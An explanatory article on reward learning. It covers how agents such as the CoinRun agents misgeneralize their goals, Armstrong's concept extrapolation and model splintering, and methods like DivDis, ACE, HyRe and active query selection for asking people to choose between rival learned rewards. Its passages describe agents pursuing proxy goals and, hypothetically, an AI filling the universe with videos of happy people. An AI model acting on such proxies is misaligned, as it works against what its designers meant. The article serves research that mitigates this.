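# Asking humans to choose between rival extensions of a learned reward

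## What are rival extrapolations of a learned reward, and why ask a person about them?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their examples, choices or corrections, instead of being given the goal as a formula. Because the examples come from a limited range of situations, several goals can fit them equally well but lead to different behaviour in new situations. The system or its designers must then decide which goal the examples reflect, and one way to do so is to ask a person.

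Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses them) to collect more reward. A reward function takes the current state of the world, the action and the state that follows, and returns a higher number for a better outcome. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets while learning and how often it meets each. Distribution shift is a change in that range once the agent is in use. A robot, for example, may meet new objects, layouts or contexts. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robots to such shifts, describes one failure in which the robot recovers a reward function that explains the training data but misses what the person wanted.

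An extrapolation extends a reward, or any other concept, from the situations in which the system learned it to new ones. Candidate rewards are reward functions that fit the training data about equally well but lead to different behaviour in new situations. Doubling every reward does not change the best course of action, so a doubled reward is not a rival to the original.

### The coin and the end of the level

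The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and must get past deadly obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting (good play on familiar levels, worse play on new ones) with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some even with 16,000. Their best agents trained on the unlimited supply and met roughly two million different levels, all with the coin on the right.

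In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained such agents on levels with the coin next to the wall at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

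The training reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn identical reward in every training level, so the training data gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Other extrapolations are possible too. In one variant the experimenters made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Yet its critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's policy and its critic had come out of the same training run with different extrapolations, both wrong.

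| Level | "Get the coin" | "Move right" | "Reach the end wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall (training) | Go to the right end | Go to the right end | Go to the right end |
| Coin in the middle | Go to the coin | Run past it to the end | Run past it to the end |
| Coin in the middle, wall permeable | Go to the coin | Pass through the wall and keep going | Stop at the wall |

"Move right" is still only an approximate description of what these agents learned, since they missed the displaced coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. They were able to learn this goal, but their original training had not rewarded them for distinguishing the coin from its location.

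When the data do not determine which candidate an agent ends up with, the choice depends on factors unrelated to what the designer meant. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns before others, and to accidents such as the random values it starts from. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used mazes with coloured shapes, but their agents tended to favour shape over colour. They trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairings of objects, including objects in colours and shapes absent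 from training. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many known examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues produced an agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests they open, and the paper argues that any current language model can explain why this would be a mistake. This is a good objection to predictions of catastrophe based on such examples, but a weaker one to the underlying problem. A model can explain the intended goal without having learned to pursue it, and even a model with good general knowledge of human purposes can face data that fit two sensible ones.

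### Happy humans and videos of happy humans

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines a higher-stakes case in which an AI learns its reward from videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as low-reward examples. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit these data, but a powerful system with the second reward would fill the universe with videos.

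In CoinRun, both candidates fit the training data perfectly. In the video case, Armstrong concedes, the video reward is always the best explanation of the training data because the data consist of videos, so a system that simply took the best fit would choose the wrong candidate. He hopes that the intended candidate ranks not far below it, since a system with a decent model of the world could much more easily connect the videos with actual people being happy than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. If he is right, producing the intended candidate is feasible, and the remaining task is to pick it out.

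### When concepts come apart

Armstrong calls what happens in both cases model splintering. The features used to define a reward break down because the world, or the system's model of it, has changed. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and reliably went along with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The definition had to change to brain death, and would have to change again if medicine learned to rebuild brains.

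On this view, nearly every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of features that happen to occur together, and a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation carries the concept over to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong places all such changes on one continuum, from repainting a car, which is plainly still a car, to replacing the basic categories of physics, after which it may be quite unclear what the old words refer to. The AI itself can also cause splintering. In one of Armstrong's toy examples, the training images show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them, and the two features separate once the AI becomes able to edit the text.

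Franklin and colleagues also cite a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to detect chest drains. Chest drains are the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the classifier was no use for diagnosis.

A bundle of correlated features can be split in very many ways, most of them of no interest. In Armstrong's example, each image has one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer can find hundreds, because every curve of every digit could be used to sort the images. A system that sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one learns that the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately. New situations, even without rewards attached, therefore show which candidates are worth distinguishing, but not which one the labeller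 meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report an agent that solved the displaced-coin problem in *CoinRun* with no new reward information, but its preference for the coin must have come from somewhere other than the reward data.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The natural response to an ambiguous data set is to collect more data. To see why that fails, it helps to treat the system's uncertainty as a probability distribution over candidates: each candidate gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the uncertainty that finite data leave behind in just this way. Bayes' rule then says how evidence should change the numbers. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability that it gave to the evidence, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. For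 two candidates A and B and data D this comes to

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

In a CoinRun level with the coin at the right end, both candidates predict the same rewards, so the first factor on the right-hand side equals 1 and the ratio doesn't change. Suppose a system gives "reach the right end" a probability of 0.8, because it is simpler, and "get the coin" 0.2. After two million more training levels, the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2. The system then shows a person one level with the coin in the middle and asks where the character should go. If people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time and this person answers "to the coin", the coin candidate's weight becomes 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and its rival's becomes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The coin candidate now has a probability of about 0.83.

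Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn the same point into a result about training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, "reach the right end") is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to fix this. Suppose they make up a share α of training, returns range from 0 to 1, and training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally on every level loses at most α, so training may accept it if α is no larger than ε, for example if α is 1% and ε is 2%. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of them, its average return will be more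 than 0.45 below the best possible.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that seeks out the levels where the policy has the greatest regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return. Under idealised training this provably prevents the failure, but the proof assumes a reliable reward signal for the true goal in the distinguishing levels. CoinRun can provide that signal because the game's code records where the coin is. A system that has learned its reward from examples has no such signal in a new situation where the candidate rewards disagree. Queries are meant to supply it by asking a person to judge between the candidates.

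### Ensembles and comparisons

Work on this problem often uses an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same data that differ in their random starting values or other settings. The data probably settle a question if the models agree on it and leave it open if they disagree. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to humans where these functions conflict. They note that a system that requires unanimity may be far too cautious, and that the result of a Bayesian average depends heavily on the starting probabilities. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the reward functions in the ensemble together represent people who disagree with one another, rather than uncertainty about what a single person meant.

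A pairwise comparison shows someone two options and asks which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to relate the answer to a reward r, sets the probability of choosing A over B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards give 50%, a reward advantage of 1 for A gives about 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives about 88%. Brown and Young found that a similar formula also fits the choices of their trained agents. In about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often.

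### Asking, and what a system could do instead

A system can proceed without asking a person in several ways. It can adopt the simplest candidate, which in CoinRun probably means running past the coin. It can average the candidates, weighting each by its probability, and accept the trade-off that the initial weights imply. Or it can choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the candidates, and give up some performance if the worst-case candidate is false.

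These are all ways of acting without finding out what the designers wanted. The designers often know whether they wanted the coin, so asking them may settle with a single answer what millions of further levels cannot. The case for asking is weaker for concepts such as liberty, which may have no settled extension for anyone to report. It also fails for certain pairs of candidates. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that an agent trained on correct labels may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and that these two policies behave differently on adversarial code outside the training data. If the engineer misjudges that code, asking the engineer will favour the wrong candidate.

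Where asking is worth trying, it takes the form of a loop, which in CoinRun would run as follows.

1. The system finds candidates: "get the coin", "move right", "reach the end wall".
2. It notices that they disagree, because a level has turned up with the coin in the middle.
3. It chooses a query, a question whose answer bears on which candidate the designers meant. A level with the coin back at the right end would be a wasted question.
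4. It reads the answer and shifts probability between the candidates, allowing for the chance that the person slipped or misunderstood. Using extra information to choose among candidates already found is called disambiguation.
5. Meanwhile it has to do something, even if that is only standing still, and the level has moving obstacles.

If candidates still disagree, the system asks again. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is a recent example from robotics. A person demonstrates a task, and the robot looks for features that might belong in the reward but for which the demonstrations provide only weak evidence. The person may have been indifferent to such a feature, or the demonstrations may not have shown that it mattered. The robot then describes in ordinary language what it is unsure about and asks the demonstrator.

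A system can also learn to ask questions from too narrow a set of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?"

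## How can a system produce rival candidates and pick one with a few labels?

Ordinary training returns a single function, so a system needs a way to produce rival candidates before it can ask about them. Training several networks from different random starting values tends to yield near-copies, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and each one settles on much the same pattern. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced an alternative called DivDis for image classifiers, which face the same problem with labels in place of rewards. DivDis trains several classifiers to fit the same labels in different ways, then uses the labels of a few new images to choose one of them.

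### Making the candidates differ

Suppose the labelled training images (the source data) show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both score 100%. DivDis also needs target data, which are unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the classifier. Here they include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

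All the candidates share most of one neural network. This common part, the backbone, converts an image into a set of features. Several small output layers, called heads, then convert the features into predictions, and each head is one candidate. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, taken over all heads i and all pairs of heads i and j:

Σ CE(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

CE(i) is the cross-entropy of head i on the source images, an error measure that falls as the head gives more probability to the correct labels. This term keeps every candidate consistent with the training data. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target images, or how many bits of information one head's prediction gives about the other's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often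 head i predicts each label on the target images with an expected frequency p, which designers can copy from the source data. Without this term, a head could keep the other two terms low by labeling every target image a cow. The designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A training step takes about twice as much computation as usual because the network has to process a batch of target images as well as a batch of source images.

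It would be simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing. The table shows why Lee and colleagues did not.

| Target image | Animal head | Animal head reversed | Background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Cow | Camel |

If the four kinds of image are equally common, the reversed head disagrees with the animal head every time and the background head disagrees with it half the time. A reward for disagreement would therefore favour the reversed head, even though it still uses only the animal. Penalising mutual information would favour the background head instead. The animal head's prediction determines the reversed head's, so the two share one bit, as two identical heads would. The animal and background heads' predictions are independent, so they share zero bits.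 DivDis therefore penalises statistical dependence between heads, which pushes them towards different features of the image.

### Choosing one

Once the heads differ, DivDis adds up the differences between their predictions on each target image and asks a person to label the images with the largest totals. It keeps the head that gets the most labels right. In the example, labeling one image of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads. Because that label selects a whole function, it also determines how the classifier will treat every later camel on grass.

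Lee and colleagues describe two other ways to choose a head. People can label a random sample of target images before training starts, but many of those labels will go to images on which the heads already agree. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how many random labels are enough to find the best head. The second method needs no target labels. People look at heat maps showing which part of a training image each head relied on, and pick the head that relied on the right part.

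### What the experiments found

The main test used Waterbirds, a data set of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the original version, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues removed these, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, while guessing would have scored 50%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, or 36.0% with the DivDis selection step added. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4% using the same selection step, so nearly all of the improvement came from having better candidates to choose from.

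DivDis also needed few labels. With 4 labelled target images, it did better than two other methods did with 128. One of those methods added the labelled images to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. The comparison slightly favours DivDis because it also learned from unlabelled target images.

In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The training set paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the intended label depended on the photograph. On new combinations, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis was more than 75% accurate. The system needed only one label to find the better head when it chose which image to have labeled, but about 32 when it picked images at random.

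Other results were weaker. On the standard version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with annotated attributes, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 81.1% for a rival method, JTT. But JTT needed labels that identified the groups to tune its settings. When tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Lee and colleagues also built four fully correlated versions of CelebA from different pairs of attributes, and DivDis led on three. On the fourth, where high cheekbones predicted wavy hair, DivDis scored 67.1%, below both ordinary training (71.9%) and a method that trains for the worst-off group (83.7%).

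The experimenters also tested DivDis on the chest X-rays, in which drains used to treat collapsed lungs had given away the diagnosis. For patients without a drain, DivDis slightly improved a standard score, from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experimenters had also sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed drains, which they could do only because somebody had already noticed the drains.

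The most instructive weak result comes from training on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. The experimenters then tested the heads on collages where the four pictures varied independently, and recorded the best head's accuracy for each picture.

| Picture that defines the correct label | 2 heads | 4 heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit (MNIST) | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
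| House number (SVHN) | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph (CIFAR) | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing gives 50%. Two heads are too few for four features, but even with four heads, none learned much about the photograph. If the designers meant the photograph, no choice among these heads would recover it.

### Other ways to make candidates differ

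Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, made the same complaint about methods that learn only two models, and added that real vision data sets seem to contain many more than two predictive features. Their own method uses each model's input gradient, which records how its prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training encourages the gradients of different models to be at right angles, so that the small changes that most affect one model's prediction barely affect another's.

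Natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so two models could satisfy the requirement through pixel patterns that never occur in a photograph and still agree on every real image. Teney and colleagues therefore penalise gradients that point away from the directions in which natural images vary, and they learn those directions from unlabelled images. They say that choosing among the resulting models requires outside information, such as labels from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of the task.

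*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposed D-BAT, which builds its candidates one at a time. The first model trains normally. Each later model has to agree with the earlier ones on the training data and disagree with them on unlabelled data from elsewhere. This is meant to spread the candidates widely enough over the possible solutions that one is close to the intended solution.

D-BAT thus uses the plain disagreement that DivDis avoids, and which method works better depends on the unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) described that data by the share of cases on which the unwanted rule happens to give the correct answer. ("OOD", out-of-distribution, refers to data unlike the training data.) For a simple two-dimensional task, they proved that D-BAT recovers the intended rule when this share is zero, and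 that a version of DivDis recovers it when the share is one half. At one half, D-BAT's second candidate is the unwanted rule with its answers reversed, which is the failure expected from the table of cows and camels. On the digit-and-photograph images, both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the share moved away from the value that suited them best. A designer can't measure the share without some correct labels, so can't easily know in advance which method to use.

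Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman worked on concept extrapolation, built a benchmark called HappyFaces around the same quantity. As in Armstrong's toy example, the labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". In some of the unlabelled images, the face and word conflict. An algorithm has to return two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which features to look for. It can then ask a person once which classifier they meant. It is better for an algorithm to need fewer conflicting images, since a system in use may have seen only a few when it has to decide. In the company's own comparison, DivDis did best when about half of the unlabelled images were in conflict, and Aligned AI had tuned a variant of its own method for much smaller proportions.

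The benchmark is easier in one respect than the problem it represents, because the number of features is known. Nobody supplies that number when a concept splinters in practice. Someone who knows that there are two features could use standard tools to sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and match two of them to the labelled groups. The two possible ways of assigning the remaining clusters would then give the two classifiers.

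### ACE and the choice between two images

The *CoinRun* agent that learned to pursue a displaced coin came from the same company. Armstrong and colleagues believed nobody had applied this kind of method to reinforcement learning before. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), had to find rival rewards for an agent's behaviour. The experiment ran in four stages.

First the agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end and recorded which situations brought a reward. A situation consists of the two latest frames and a bar whose shade of grey encodes the agent's action. It includes two frames because a single frame doesn't show which way the character is moving. Then the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving a reward signal. It moved mainly right and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps.

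ACE produced two candidate rewards from the old and new material, one high at the right-hand end and the other high at the coin. The system could then show a person one image that each candidate scored highly and ask which image deserved the reward. The person's choice gives one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the random-coin levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

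| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The first figure is so high because a character that just keeps going right often runs into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measure success as the gain over that figure, which is 3.63 points for the standard agent and 16.20 for the ACE agent, more than four times as much. The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the ratio. In one level, the standard agent misses the coin and jumps against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turns round and goes back for it.

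The version that maximises the average, which Armstrong and colleagues call prudent, needed no answer from anyone and achieved about half of the improvement over the standard agent, so the person's choice accounts for at most the other half. It may account for less, because the paper describes the additional 100,000 time steps of training only for the agent with the chosen reward. That is little compared with the 200 million steps of the original training, but it took place in the kind of level used for the test, so some of the gain may come from practice. The experiment also lacks an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so it is unclear whether the agent with the chosen reward missed the coin in 28% of levels because that reward was imperfect or because the game is difficult.

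The paper calls ACE's algorithm proprietary and doesn't explain its central step, how it produces the two candidates, so nobody else can repeat the work from the description. The evidence comes from a single game, and the experimenters knew beforehand which two goals they wanted to separate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later addressed fully correlated data under the same name. As its title indicates, that work relies on selective disagreement, meaning that the candidates differ on some but not all of the new cases.

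### When the intended candidate is missing

A selection step always picks one of the candidates, even if all of them are wrong. DivDis keeps the head with the best score, however low that score is, and the two-image question in *CoinRun* has two possible answers. If ACE had produced "move right" and "reach the end wall", the person would have had to choose between two wrong rewards or refuse.

A single label can never show that both heads are wrong. With two heads and two possible labels, one head always matches the person's answer on an image where they disagree. More labels can reveal the failure. Suppose the designers meant the photograph in the collages, but the two heads had learned the digit and the house number. On 16 images where the heads disagree, each would get about 8 right, so a winner with only 9 or 10 right should make the designers suspicious. One label was enough with digits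 and photographs, but designers can rely on so few labels only if they know the intended head is in the set.

Benoit and colleagues studied this first stage by itself. They assumed a selector that always picks the best available candidate, so any remaining failure had to come from the candidates. They proved that a diverse set of candidates doesn't always include a good one. For example, if the correct labels for four new images are 1111, seven candidates could label them 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110 and 0000. Any two of these candidates agree on at most half of the images, but none gets more than half right. The theorem extends this to larger sets, where there can be nearly twice as many such candidates as images.

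In an early success of DivDis, 20 heads spread out over all the solutions to a small classification task. They could do this because each head could only draw a straight line between the two classes, and few straight lines fit the data. A large neural network can fit the same training labels and then label the new images in practically any way. With two classes and 100 new images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, and even two hundred heads cover almost none of them.

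The methods work only if the network's inductive biases make the intended candidate one of the functions it learns readily. Benoit and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the network's architecture and its pretraining on other images. On fully correlated Waterbirds and on a set of pictures of household and office items, the best network beat the next best by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both, and performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was a poor guide to which network to choose. DivDis with the second-best network reached only 49.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds.

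Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT with the same training images and two sets of unlabelled images they had constructed. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet, a common design for image recognition, scored 56.7%. With the other set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Testing a candidate generator on one collection of new situations may therefore tell a team little about how the generator will perform on another.

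Training more candidates didn't help. Going from two to five left D-BAT at 57.1% on Waterbirds and DivDis at about 50%, and DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suggest building the candidates from different architectures so that they don't all share the same weaknesses. The existing approach, training models to disagree on supplied examples, also takes a lot of computation, according to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024).

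### From classifiers to reward models

Yoonho Lee, the first author of the DivDis paper, later applied the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies according to what people prefer. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe, which puts 100 heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters and increases the parameter count by 0.03%. To make the heads differ, HyRe adds a small random network to each head's output and keeps that network fixed during training, rather than penalizing agreement between heads.

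HyRe keeps all the heads, whereas DivDis keeps only the winner. After a person labels a few pairs of replies, HyRe gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the number of pairs it got wrong. A head with no mistakes counts e² (about 7.4) times as much as a head with two. This is a version of Bayes' rule that uses the number of errors in place of a probability.

The accuracies below are from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each label count covers one kind of data in the test.

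| | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| After 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| After 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| After 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen with the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The paper claims gains from one to five labels. For the smaller model, one label made performance worse than that of the reward model it started from, and five labels brought it level. The last row shows that much better combinations of heads were available than the ones selected with ten labels, which suggests that selection was limiting the method in this case.

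In other tests, the heads themselves seem to have limited the results. On people's judgements of which replies are harmless, reweighting the heads raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while training directly on such judgements gave 73.3%. Reweighting also brought no improvement over equal weights on four data sets in which the material had changed, rather than the people's preferences. Lee and colleagues point out that reweighting cannot recover a target that the heads do not cover, and they suspect that the right behaviour was such a target.

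That pattern limits what HyRe can contribute to concept extrapolation. HyRe did best when the open question was whose preferences to follow, but model splintering is mostly a change in the material, like the moved coin in *CoinRun*. HyRe's tests also don't include an agent that acts on the chosen reward. In the closest experiment, the model picked the best of several written summaries, and 16 labels raised its win rate from 61.4% with equal weights to 63.5%.

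Two later papers each develop one half of DivDis. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) tries to find the best model in an existing collection by labelling as few well-chosen cases as possible from an unlabelled pool. This suits people who download models from public repositories, but the collection may not contain a good one. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains diverging heads and uses their disagreement to spot outliers, images that belong to none of the known classes. The same method could help a system recognise when to ask a human about a new case, before anyone has decided which candidates to compare.

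More diversity is not always better. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained ensembles on labels that annotators disagreed on, and compared training that preserves disagreement among the models with training that suppresses it. Which worked better depended on how the annotators disagreed.

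## Which cases should be shown to the person?

In the digit-and-photograph test, DivDis needed far fewer labels when it chose which images to have labeled than when it picked them at random. This matters because the answer to a pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information, however long the person takes.

Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which cases to have labelled. Most of its rules are to show the person the cases the system is most uncertain about. The rules differ in how they measure uncertainty, and some lead to unnecessary questions that others avoid.

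### Committees and votes

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the simplest of these rules, query by committee, in 1992. The system asks about the case on which the members of an ensemble (the committee) disagree most. In an ensemble of reward models, each model votes for the option in a pair to which it assigns the higher reward, so the system asks about a pair that splits sixteen models 8 to 8 before one that splits them 12 to 4.

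Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to people's comparisons of short video clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked about the pairs whose predicted preferences varied most between models. They called the rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than asking about random pairs. According to Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ensemble disagreement is nonetheless the most common rule based on uncertainty, and it is popular with neural networks because more exact methods require a lot of computation for models of that size.

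In such a rule, "variance" can measure how evenly the models' votes split or how far apart their probabilities are, depending on whether each model outputs a vote or a probability. Suppose one model gives option A a 51% chance and another gives it 49%. Their votes are opposed, so the variance of the votes is 0.25, the highest possible, but the variance of the probabilities is only 0.0001. A system that counts votes would give this pair of options high priority, although both models assign the options nearly equal probabilities.

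### Removing part of the version space

The version space is the set of candidates consistent with the answers so far. Volume removal picks the question guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of it, whichever answer the person gives. A question that splits the candidates evenly always removes half, so ten such questions would reduce 1,024 candidates to one. If one answer would remove 90% and the other 10%, the question guarantees only 10%. The method is called volume removal because a reward function usually depends on adjustable numbers, so the candidates fill a region of space and each answer cuts off part of it.

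Earlier methods of this kind worked only for rewards that are weighted sums of preset features. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, extended the approach to neural networks. Nobody can compute the exact region of surviving networks, so their method, HSBC, works with a sample of 16. It generates new robot movements, pairs segments of them with segments of older ones, and gives each pair a disagreement score:

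score = 4 × (votes for A) × (votes for B) / 16².

A unanimous vote scores 0 and an even split scores 1. HSBC rejects any pair that scores 0.75 or less. A 12–4 split scores exactly 0.75, so the person sees a pair only if at least five of the sixteen networks are in the minority.

After a batch of ten answers, HSBC discards the networks that contradict them. Discarding a network for a single mismatch is risky, since one wrong answer would permanently remove the true reward. Xie and colleagues therefore let designers set an allowance for wrong answers. With an allowance of 20%, HSBC keeps a network if it matches at least eight of the ten. In a simulated walking task with no wrong answers, HSBC scored 459 and a baseline built on an earlier method, PEBBLE, scored 444. When 30% of the answers were wrong, HSBC scored 417 and the baseline 277. The experimenters had set the allowance equal to the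 true error rate, which designers would rarely know. Guessing too high seems fairly safe, since an allowance of 30% did little harm when 20% of the answers were wrong. An allowance of zero hurt performance badly.

Those scores mostly concern wrong answers. Xie and colleagues tested selection separately on the same walking task, using thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and reported that asking about disagreement sped up learning. By their formula, even a threshold of 0 rejects unanimous pairs, so the test compares stricter and looser versions of the rule without a purely random baseline. A computer program gave all the answers, using the true reward.

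### Information gain

The HSBC score equals four times the variance of the votes, so it too can send a person pairs on which every network is close to indifferent. Information gain corrects this by separating two reasons for being unsure of an answer. The system may not know which candidate is right, or the person's choice may be hard to predict even for someone who does know. For a set of candidates c with probabilities P(c),

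information gain = H(answer) − Σ P(c) × H(answer | c).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.29 bits when p is 95%, and 0 when p is 100%.

For the first term, the system averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by each candidate's probability, and takes the entropy of the average. This measures the total uncertainty about the answer, whatever its cause. For the second, it takes the entropy of each candidate's prediction and then averages those entropies. This measures the uncertainty that would remain if the right candidate were known. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

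Suppose a system in CoinRun gives "get the coin" and "move right" a probability of 50% each, and can show a person one of two pairs of clips. In the first pair, both clips show the character standing still at the start of the level. Both candidates assign these clips equal reward, so under either candidate the person is equally likely to choose either clip. In the second pair, one clip shows the character taking a coin in the middle of the level and the other shows it running past the coin.

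| | Standing still in both clips | Taking the coin or running past |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the first clip, under "get the coin" | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of choosing the first clip, under "move right" | 50% | 5% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total uncertainty (first term) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty each candidate leaves (second term) | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
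| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

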